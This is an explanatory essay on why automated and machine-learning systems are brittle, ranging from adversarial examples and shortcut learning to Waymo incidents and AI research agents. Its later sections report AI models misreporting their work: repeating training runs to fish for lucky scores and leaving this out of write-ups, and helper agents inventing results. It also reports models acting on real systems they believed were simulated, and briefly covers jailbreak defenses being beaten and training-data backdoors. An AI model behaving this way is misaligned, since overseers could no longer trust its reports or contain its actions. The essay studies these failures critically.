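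But a confidence figure doesn't help people who have nothing to add to the prediction. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed an AI's predictions more when its displayed confidence was high, yet their decisions were no more accurate overall. If a program is 60 percent sure and the person alone would be right only 55 percent of the time, passing the case to the person makes the result worse. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it sets a fixed penalty of 0.2 for passing a case to a person, when the penalty should include the person's own errors.

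Other changes to the display may help more than teaching people when to trust the automation. Liu, who proposed stress-testing people by giving them unreliable advice, cites a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, while feedback meant to calibrate their trust added little. In another study Liu cites, misleading advice influenced people less when they had asked for help than when it arrived unasked. None of these experiments tested people after months of mostly false alarms, which a detector with 53 false alarms for every real one would produce.

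### What a system's own model leaves out

A skeptic could object that a system cannot flag what its own model leaves out. Better confidence estimates would not have helped MYCIN with the cholera patient, because it would have calculated them from a model that did not represent death.

The objection holds for confidence but not for all detection. The tick detector only has to measure how far the photograph is from the others, which it can do without identifying the tick. In this respect it is like the fence around a factory robot.

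A detector can respond only to what it measures. If two situations produce identical inputs, no program can sound an alarm for only one of them. The instruments on American Eagle flight 4184 did not register the ridge of ice until the ailerons moved, so no analysis of their readings could have found it earlier. The choice of measurement also matters, because a detector that compares only colors will treat a tick the color of a mole as familiar.

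Tests also can't measure how well a detector catches cases that nobody has thought of. The 95 percent in the false-alarm example would have to come from a test on unfamiliar photographs that somebody chose. A detector that catches ticks, tattoos and coffee stains may still miss a rare infection. AA-Omniscience has a similar limitation, since its makers already know the answer to each question.

A system can find some of these gaps by comparing its predictions with what happens next. For example, the software in the automated truck heading for a wall can detect that the brakes are weaker than expected, even if it has no concept of a wet road. But by then the truck is too close to the wall to stop. To find out in time, the software would have to test the brakes earlier by stopping hard on an empty stretch of road.

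## How machine-learning systems fail differently from engineered automation

The engineers who set the truck's switching distance had written down their assumption that the brakes slow the truck by 5 m/s², so they knew which assumption could fail. Developers of a program that learns to recognize skin spots don't write in any such number. They start with a general formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a computer adjusts the weights until the program correctly labels most of a large set of example photographs.

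*Engineered automation*, such as an autopilot, follows rules that people wrote, while a *machine-learning system* follows whatever rules its trained weights happen to compute. As a result, the two tend to fail differently.

| | Engineered automation | Machine-learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Is the competence envelope written down? | Largely, as limits and assumptions | Only indirectly, in the training examples |
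| Does the system announce a failure? | Often, if designers foresaw it | Rarely, unless designers add a detector |
| Do similar inputs get similar results? | Usually, except at known switching points | Usually, but a tiny change can flip the answer |
| Can engineers trace and repair a fault? | Usually, to a part or a piece of code | They can retrain the system, with less certain results |
| Do all copies fail together? | Yes, if they share a design | Yes, if they share the same weights |

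The designers of the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 knew how far it could turn the control wheel. The limits of the skin program depend on its training photographs. Its developers can count how many show dark skin or came from cheap phones, but they can't tell from those counts how well the program will do on a new combination of skin tone and camera.

An alarm sounded when the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected, but a program that classifies skin lesions gives no warning when it mistakes a tick for a mole, unless someone has added a check for unfamiliar inputs.

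A small change in input can abruptly change a learned system's behavior at a point nobody chose. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that in generative AI, small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip performance in ways that are hard to predict. A cruise control, by contrast, opens the throttle slightly more for a slightly steeper hill. Engineered systems do change abruptly at some points, as when an A330 changes its control law, but engineers chose those points and can look them up.

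After the JetBlue dive, Airbus could essentially reverse a recent software update. If the skin program classifies a harmless birthmark as a melanoma, its developers won't find a faulty line of code, because a huge number of weights contribute to the answer. They can add pictures of birthmarks and retrain the program, but they must then retest it on everything else, since retraining may have changed other answers.

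Both engineered automation and machine-learning systems can have the same failure across many units. About 6,000 Airbus jets needed attention because of the same software. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026).

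### Distribution shift

A machine-learning system does best on cases like those it was trained on. ObjectNet, a 2019 test, shows how much this matters by using photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, whereas ordinary photo collections mostly show objects in their usual places.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition model. It labeled 75.9 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, the usual test, but only 25.9 percent on ObjectNet. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the change in images, because the ObjectNet figure covers only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, and those 113 appear to be harder than average.

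More training data helps a lot. A larger model trained on far more pictures scored 86.2 percent on ImageNet and 52.0 percent on ObjectNet. By 2022, Google's CoCa model, trained on billions of pictures, had reached 82.7 percent on ObjectNet.

Even systems with extensive experience can still fail in rare conditions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

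### Shortcut learning

A program can also learn to rely on a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data but not in use, a problem called *shortcut learning*. Doctors, for instance, often mark the skin with ink around a spot they suspect is cancerous. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma-detection program on 130 spots, with and without ink markings. Of the 107 harmless moles among them, the program flagged 17 as melanomas without the ink and 58 with it.

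The ink is a useful clue in the training photographs because it records a doctor's judgment. But as D'Amour and colleagues point out, it won't be there when the program is supposed to help the doctor make that judgment. Suppose ink surrounds 80 percent of the melanomas in a collection and 10 percent of the moles. A program that relied only on ink would get 85 percent right on a test with equal numbers of each, but it would miss every melanoma in a clinic where nobody had drawn on the patients yet.

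An ordinary test cannot expose a model's reliance on ink, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and have the same ink. Developers have to suspect a particular shortcut and remove it, as Winkler's team did.

Recent models seem to take shortcuts too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that handle both pictures and text fail at tasks that require looking repeatedly. A model asked to follow a tangled line may guess where it ends without tracing it, and a model asked to compare two shapes may rely on learned expectations instead of measuring them.

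### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a system fail. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, took a photograph that a program labeled a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. They changed the color values by amounts too small to see, and the program labeled the result a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

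Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple program multiplies each of a picture's 150,000 color values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "melanoma" if the total is above zero. The weights are all about 0.005 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the total, raises it by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5

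Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the total by only

√150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.02.

The chosen changes have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones, so a program can cope well with random noise from a camera and still fail when someone chooses the noise. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

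Training a network on altered examples helps, but in an experiment with handwritten digits, the attack still fooled the network 17.9 percent of the time after such training, down from 89.4 percent before.

In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses meant to stop text from tricking a language model into misbehaving. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defenses. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

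Attackers can also tamper with the training data. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that attackers may implant a backdoor, which leaves a model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. These weaknesses matter most where somebody wants the system to fail. Bad weather and worn signs can confuse a car, but an attacker can search for the pattern that would confuse it most.

### Equal on the test, different in use

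D'Amour and colleagues found that programs trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that shortcuts in the data are not the whole problem. They trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Then they tested all fifty copies on ordinary and altered pictures.

| Test | Average correct | Standard deviation among the copies |
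|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary pictures but about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its score on altered ones, so a developer could not find the copy that would handle altered pictures best by choosing the one that scored highest on ordinary pictures.

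The researchers call this *underspecification* because the training and testing procedure does not determine which of many equally good programs the developer gets. They also found it in medical programs. Ten versions of a program for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

Developers can test directly for the behavior they need, such as coping with a new camera, and keep a version that passes. They can also run several copies and ask a person whenever the copies disagree. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 50.9 percent of the pictures on average, so disagreement would catch many errors. But the copies agreed on the other 49.1 percent, and each was right on only 25.9 percent of the pictures, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 49.1 − 25.9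 = 23.2 percent. Voting had the same weakness in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Random seeds still matter for language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the seed significantly affected both overall scores and individual answers after further training on a particular task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a model meant to reason in Greek that differed only in the seed. Two scored about 76 percent and the third scored 68.7 percent. This gap was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method. Three runs are too few to show how often a bad one occurs. The test exposed the bad run here, but underspecification is more dangerous when every copy gets the same score, because the developer then has no reason to look further.

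### The jagged frontier

People tend to judge whether a tool can do a task by how hard the task looks to them, which works poorly for learned systems. Researchers call the limit of a model's abilities a *jagged frontier* because the model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of them used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 tasks about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced answers that graders rated over 40 percent better.

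Another task looked just as suitable. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to develop, and details in the notes changed the conclusion. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it.

Because the researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, the experiment cannot show how common such tasks are. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that, in the experiment, blind reliance on the AI's output was associated with worse performance, and even experienced professionals working on tasks close to their daily jobs often failed to see when the AI was likely to mislead them.

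Newer measurements differ on how jagged the frontier is. A test by Zhang, Tao and colleagues contains 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people solved 96.1 percent on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved three. More reasoning barely helped. AI agents that could write their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7 and 50.6 percent but often failed to notice when those programs made mistakes. The researchers chose the puzzles to expose a weakness, and both companies have released newer models since.

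AI performance looks much more even across tasks in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). Average scores across 29 kinds of work ranged from 70.9 percent, for identifying business opportunities, to nearly perfect, for well-defined analysis. On only 43 of 615 questions did all three models tested score 70 percent or lower. The best single model scored 88.3 percent, and taking the best of the three answers to each question would have raised that to 92.8 percent, so the models had partly different weak points.

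Users therefore cannot assume that what they learn about one model applies to another, and their knowledge also goes out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several areas where people still do better than AI, but some of its scores date from 2023 and 2024.

Unpredictable errors take a long time to catch, even when they are rare. Suppose two tools each give 90 correct answers out of 100, and checking an answer takes five minutes. If one tool fails only on tax questions, and there are ten of those, a user can catch every error in 50 minutes. If the other tool's errors could be anywhere, the user has to check all 100 answers, which takes more than eight hours. People who skip the checking will usually have no problems, which makes them less likely to check next time.

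### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's safety record is similarly uneven. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of roughly 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Unlike Waymo's own comparison, this one came from outside the company. The advantage varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

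Yet in April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, a mistake most drivers would expect to avoid. According to Waymo's recall filing, the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would fix only the first fault.

Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated the software and gradually resumed them from late July. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers. Three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

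On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries in the incidents. A spokesperson for the state's regulator told KQED that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

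It is hard to tell how often the cars failed without knowing how many closed freeway lanes they encountered. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave nearly three million rides in those 40 days, so there was about one incident for every 260,000 rides, but most rides never came near a closed freeway lane. The failure rate would be about 1 percent if the cars encountered 1,000 closures and 22 percent if they encountered 50. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require data on how often they enter closed lanes.

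The case is better evidence about repairs, because an update meant to keep the cars out of construction zones did not keep all of them out. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations came after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed.

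Outsiders cannot tell how far machine learning is to blame. A hand-written rule could also produce wrong priorities, and engineers release bad patches for conventional software too. But engineers can usually read a corrected hand-written rule and work out which closures it covers, whereas they have to test a learned rule on many closures and hope that the next one is similar to those they tested.

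### Where the contrast is weaker

Learned systems often lose accuracy gradually as conditions get worse, whereas a conventional program might reject the file or stop working. ResNet-50, for example, still recognized 60.7 percent of pictures after a severe change in brightness. Gradual decline is an advantage when a hospital's cameras slowly age and somebody tracks the results. But the average falls because individual answers switch from right to wrong, and a patient whose melanoma is misread is not helped by the program's correct answers for other patients.

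Learning also lets a system handle inputs that nobody wrote a rule for. Nobody could list every way of writing the digit 7, but a network trained on thousands of examples can usually recognize one in unfamiliar handwriting.

Companies can also correct a whole fleet at once, which is faster than human drivers can learn from one another's mistakes. One Waymo car followed an officer's hand signals, then had a collision when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo changed how its cars respond to such signals and finished the update on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall. Frequent updates also make a safety record harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that many of Waymo's recorded miles come from versions of the technology that may differ from today's.

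Engineered automation can also have undocumented limits, as with MCAS and the hospital's start-up files. Even documented limits reflect what the designers believed, which can be wrong or incomplete.

Many machines combine learned programs with written rules. In a simple automated car, a learned program might recognize traffic cones while a written rule prohibits driving between them. Engineers could check the rule by reading it, but it would protect the workers behind the cones only if the learned program recognized the cones.

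## Whether general-purpose AI escapes brittleness

A program that can recognize only traffic cones cannot tell that a lane is closed when a road crew marks it with barrels and a handwritten sign. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind current chatbots, can read the sign and work out what the barrels are for. Lenat and colleagues argued in 1985 that programs were brittle because they lacked this kind of everyday knowledge. If they were right, general-purpose models may solve the problem they set out to fix.

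### "A little more technology will be enough, this time"

In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods writes that he has been pointing out the brittleness of autonomous systems since 1987. He says people have played the problem down because they expected the next advance in AI, algorithms or control theory to end it. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) sums up this hope as "A little more technology will be enough, this time", a line he dates to 1984.

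He thinks the hope is mistaken because resources are always finite and the world keeps changing. An AI model's training data ends on some date, and the model has limited time, computing power and information for each task. Conditions change partly because people use new technology to attempt more. If software halves the time it takes to plan a delivery, a company may promise twice as many deliveries and send its drivers to places they don't know.

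On the podcast Profound, Woods compared the current boom with the AI "gold rush" of the 1980s, which he saw from inside. He recalled that only one of the startups expected to change the world was still active a few years later, and by then it was selling advanced software engineering instead of AI. He said such periods are both a bubble and a real advance, and that the advance changes what people do and shifts overload and risk without eliminating them.

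Woods's two premises, that resources are finite and that the world changes, imply that every AI system has a limit somewhere. They don't imply that the limit is close or that performance collapses beyond it. Nor do they imply that people's limits are farther out, since the premises apply as much to pilots, nurses and hospitals as to machines. Past disappointments are better evidence, but expert systems were so different from current models that their failures are a weak guide. Finding out whether general-purpose AI is brittle requires looking at where its limits are now and how its performance falls beyond them.

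### Tasks that nobody specified

General models have recently done well on tasks far outside the envelope of any earlier program. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Jarred Sumner wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

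People have also used general models to read old ciphers. According to an October 2026 AFP report, the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. The list is better evidence than the letter because it also includes ciphers that nobody has cracked.

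OpenAI did not build GPT-6 Astra to read Napoleonic ciphers, whereas MYCIN's designers had to supply every concept it used. A general model asked about MYCIN's cholera patient would almost certainly recommend replacing the lost fluids. A model that can write and run programs can also create new responses. Ashby's law still applies, but nobody can count such a model's responses in advance the way one can count the columns in his table.

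General-purpose AI can do mathematics, port software and read ciphers, so it is not rigid, unlike the machines Woods was describing in 2015. One of his slides lists "generic flexibility" among the promised benefits of automation and contrasts it with the rigid systems that people actually received.

The limits of AI are also changing quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. A list of things AI can't do may therefore be out of date by the time it has been checked.

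### Research questions without an answer key

General models have done much worse at open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

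GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. It achieved 35 percent under a more generous assessment, but its technique also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If 20 runs differ only by luck and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will average almost two standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. As with MYCIN's advice on cholera, a reader could not tell from the output that anything had gone wrong.

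Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. It worked as an *agent*, planning and carrying out a long series of actions with little supervision. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results on a six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

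The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the surrounding software. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a forecast on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Instead, the agents got stuck in their plans. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on an approach after five. The other was supposed to design a detector for distribution shift. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, argued that no such detector could exist, and spent the remaining days supporting that conclusion. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, and raised many of the same objections the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.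 Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

This resembles Woods and Branlat's third failure pattern, in which people get stuck in outdated behavior. The agents adapted well when a computer crashed but hardly ever reconsidered the project as a whole. They also had to hand in something, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result.

When the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses, although this agent did find and use data with a real distribution shift.

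Neither test compared AI with human researchers who had the same question, time and money. Epoch AI compared its models with a method that people had published because it worked, and many human attempts to invent such a method presumably fail. The researchers who graded the AI's papers in the other study had worked on their questions for months. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced the design.

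Even so, both groups found that agents could run experiments but could not turn them into a useful new result. Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the human method during training. They still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

### When a model has the wrong picture of its surroundings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a failure that happened outside research. During security tests, Claude models were told that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to real systems, and they acted on those systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and judged the behavior misaligned.

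Woods listed this problem on a 2015 slide among the traits of literal-minded machines, which "can't tell if their model of the world is the world they are in". MYCIN lacked the concept it needed, whereas the Claude models had the relevant evidence and could understand it but gave it too little weight, so general knowledge can supply a missing concept without ensuring that a model weighs the evidence well.

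People make this mistake too. The pilots of China Airlines flight 006 saw their attitude indicators spin and concluded that the instruments had failed. An office worker who expects a fire drill may ignore the smell of smoke. The incidents also don't show how often models make the mistake, since that would require knowing how often they noticed a problem and stopped.

### Why checkable tasks are easier

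Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. The successes with mathematics, software and ciphers were all on verifiable tasks. A FrontierMath problem has a known answer, the old version of a program shows what the new version should do, and a correctly decoded letter makes sense.

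Checking helps at two stages. During training, developers can let a model attempt a verifiable task many times and automatically reward each success. In use, an agent can run a test, see that its attempt failed, and try something else. Neither the developer nor the agent has a quick and dependable test for a question such as "Is this line of research worth another week?", because the answer may not come for months, if ever.

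There is fairly good evidence for a gap but little evidence that it is growing. All three authors also worked on the study in which experts rejected the agents' papers, so their essay does not independently support that study. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to measure both kinds of performance repeatedly, and they have only just begun to do this for open-ended research.

Some results suggest that AI is improving on less tidy tasks as well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real work from their own organization, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier attempt, but the tasks were different. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models,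 including the two newer models in the title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, so its abilities remain uneven. He adds that the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to catch, because an operator can't easily watch for a weakness that is hard to describe.

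### Errors and recovery over many steps

The value of checking grows with the length of a task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 = 0.366, or about 37 percent.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage. The chance of completing *n* steps becomes

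(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^n

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes many mistakes can still port half a million lines of code, partly because it can repair them. Repairing nine errors out of ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. If a change breaks the program, an error message or a failed test usually reveals it.

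Kirgis and colleagues found that recovery worked the same way in their research projects. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught the problem each time. But no error message appears when an agent gives up on a promising idea too early.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. If an agent misunderstands the question at the start, it may carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still fail. A check that rests on the same misunderstanding will not catch the error. In the table, such an error belongs to the share that the agent never repairs.

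The best-known measure of progress on long tasks also depends heavily on the required reliability. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported in May that this length had grown from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours.

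If the risk of a fatal error were the same for every minute of a task, a model that completes half of 12-hour tasks would complete 90 percent of 1.8-hour tasks and 99 percent of tasks lasting about ten minutes. This is a rough guide, because agents recover from some errors and newer models have come out since May. A 50 percent success rate is fine for solving a cipher, where a failed attempt does little harm, but unacceptable for changing the settings of a working power grid.

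### Consistency apart from average accuracy

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by giving an agent each task several times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

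Consistency is 1 if every attempt at a task has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. Two agents can both succeed 80 percent of the time but differ in consistency. One always completes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80 percent chance of completing each task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Which agent is more useful depends on whether someone can check the results. With a reliable check, the inconsistent agent can try each task up to three times and succeed at 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent of them, while the consistent agent will never complete the two tasks it fails. If nobody can check the results, the consistent agent is easier to work with, because users can learn which tasks to give to a person. A high score on the measure doesn't indicate success, since an agent that failed every attempt would also score 1.

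Rabanser and colleagues also tested how well agents cope with disturbances. They made tools time out, changed date formats, reordered data and reworded instructions, then divided accuracy under each kind of disturbance by normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75. They use the term "practical brittleness" for agents that fail when a database returns its columns differently.

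A February 2026 study measured the reliability of AI agents by combining their consistency, their robustness and how well their stated confidence predicted their success. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. This is evidence that models don't automatically become dependable as they become more capable, though several generations of models have been released since the study.

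It also tests robustness more than brittleness in Woods's sense, because the researchers chose the disturbances in advance. A single ratio can't show how abruptly performance falls. To see this, a tester could make 1 percent of an agent's tool calls fail, then 5, 10 and 20 percent, and plot its performance. A steady slope would mean the agent degrades gracefully, while a sudden drop would show where its envelope ends.

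Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of the combined score, because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most AI agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, because dangerous actions can still lead to a good result. It also recommends testing whether agents that act on outside systems can recover.

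### Whether AI can help during a surprise

AI can encounter surprises itself, but it might also help people handle them, by supplying some of the extra capacity that a hospital gets from calling in more staff. Software companies are a good place to look for this, because when an online service fails, engineers have to find the cause quickly, often in systems they didn't build.

Early trials of general-purpose AI went badly. In 2025 Saurabh Jha and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere introduced ITBench, a set of realistic technical problems. Agents built on models much weaker than current ones resolved fewer than one in seven of the problems that involved keeping services running. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of work on computer security, describes a 2025 evaluation in which language models summarized incidents. Without structured reasoning and tools, the models struggled with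 complex cases and needed human help to produce useful results.

Later work is more favorable to general models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that language models in simple setups diagnose the causes of failures better than agents designed specifically for the job. This fits the idea that flexibility helps when the cause could be almost anywhere. However, tests of diagnosis usually rely on failures that somebody planted or has already explained, because otherwise nobody could score the answers, so they include few fundamental surprises.

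*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who protect organizations from cyberattacks, describes a participant whose work required interpreting logs from an unfamiliar wireless controller. The participant gave a language model the device's documentation and then the logs, and said this "helped a lot". Many others also found such help useful, especially with unfamiliar systems and under time pressure. These reports show that staff valued the help, but not whether it made them solve problems faster or make fewer mistakes.

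Whether an AI diagnosis saves time depends on how often it is right in the kind of incident at hand. Suppose engineers working alone need 60 minutes to find a fault. An AI model suggests a cause within a minute, and checking the suggestion takes ten. If the suggestion is wrong, the engineers start again from the beginning. The average time is then

11 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes,

where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is right. In familiar incidents, where *p* might be 60 percent, the average falls to 35 minutes. In a strange one, where *p* might be 10 percent, it rises to 65. The break-even point is 11 ÷ 60, or about 18 percent. The loss could be larger if the engineers behave like Layton's pilots and accept a poor suggestion. It could be smaller if a wrong suggestion still rules something out.

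AI can also add capacity by taking over routine work. In the hypothetical robotaxi fleet during a blackout, 600 moving cars would send 120 requests a minute, and the 20 remote workers could answer only 40. If an AI model safely answered three-quarters of the requests, the workers would receive 30 a minute and could keep up. A company can start more copies of a model far faster than it can train new workers. But the copies may all make the same mistake. If the model misjudged one kind of dark intersection, it could send cars into danger all over the city.

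Extra copies of an AI model are useful only if they are available during the emergency. At the hospital that lost its computers for 67 hours, a model might have searched the old records and found the forgotten project that had changed the start-up permissions. But a model running on the hospital's own network would have been unavailable during the outage, unlike the finance employees who carried test results around the building.

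By Bainbridge's reasoning about process plants, a company that relies on AI to resolve most ordinary incidents may also have fewer and less practiced engineers in reserve for the incidents the AI can't resolve.

No trial mentioned here compares teams with and without AI in events that neither the people nor the model were prepared for. Woods (2025) recommends testing how well people and software agents coordinate when events disrupt their work. A software company could do this in its regular emergency drills by randomly assigning teams to work with or without AI. The drills would include both familiar failures and new ones designed by outsiders. In some drills, the outage should also disable the AI.
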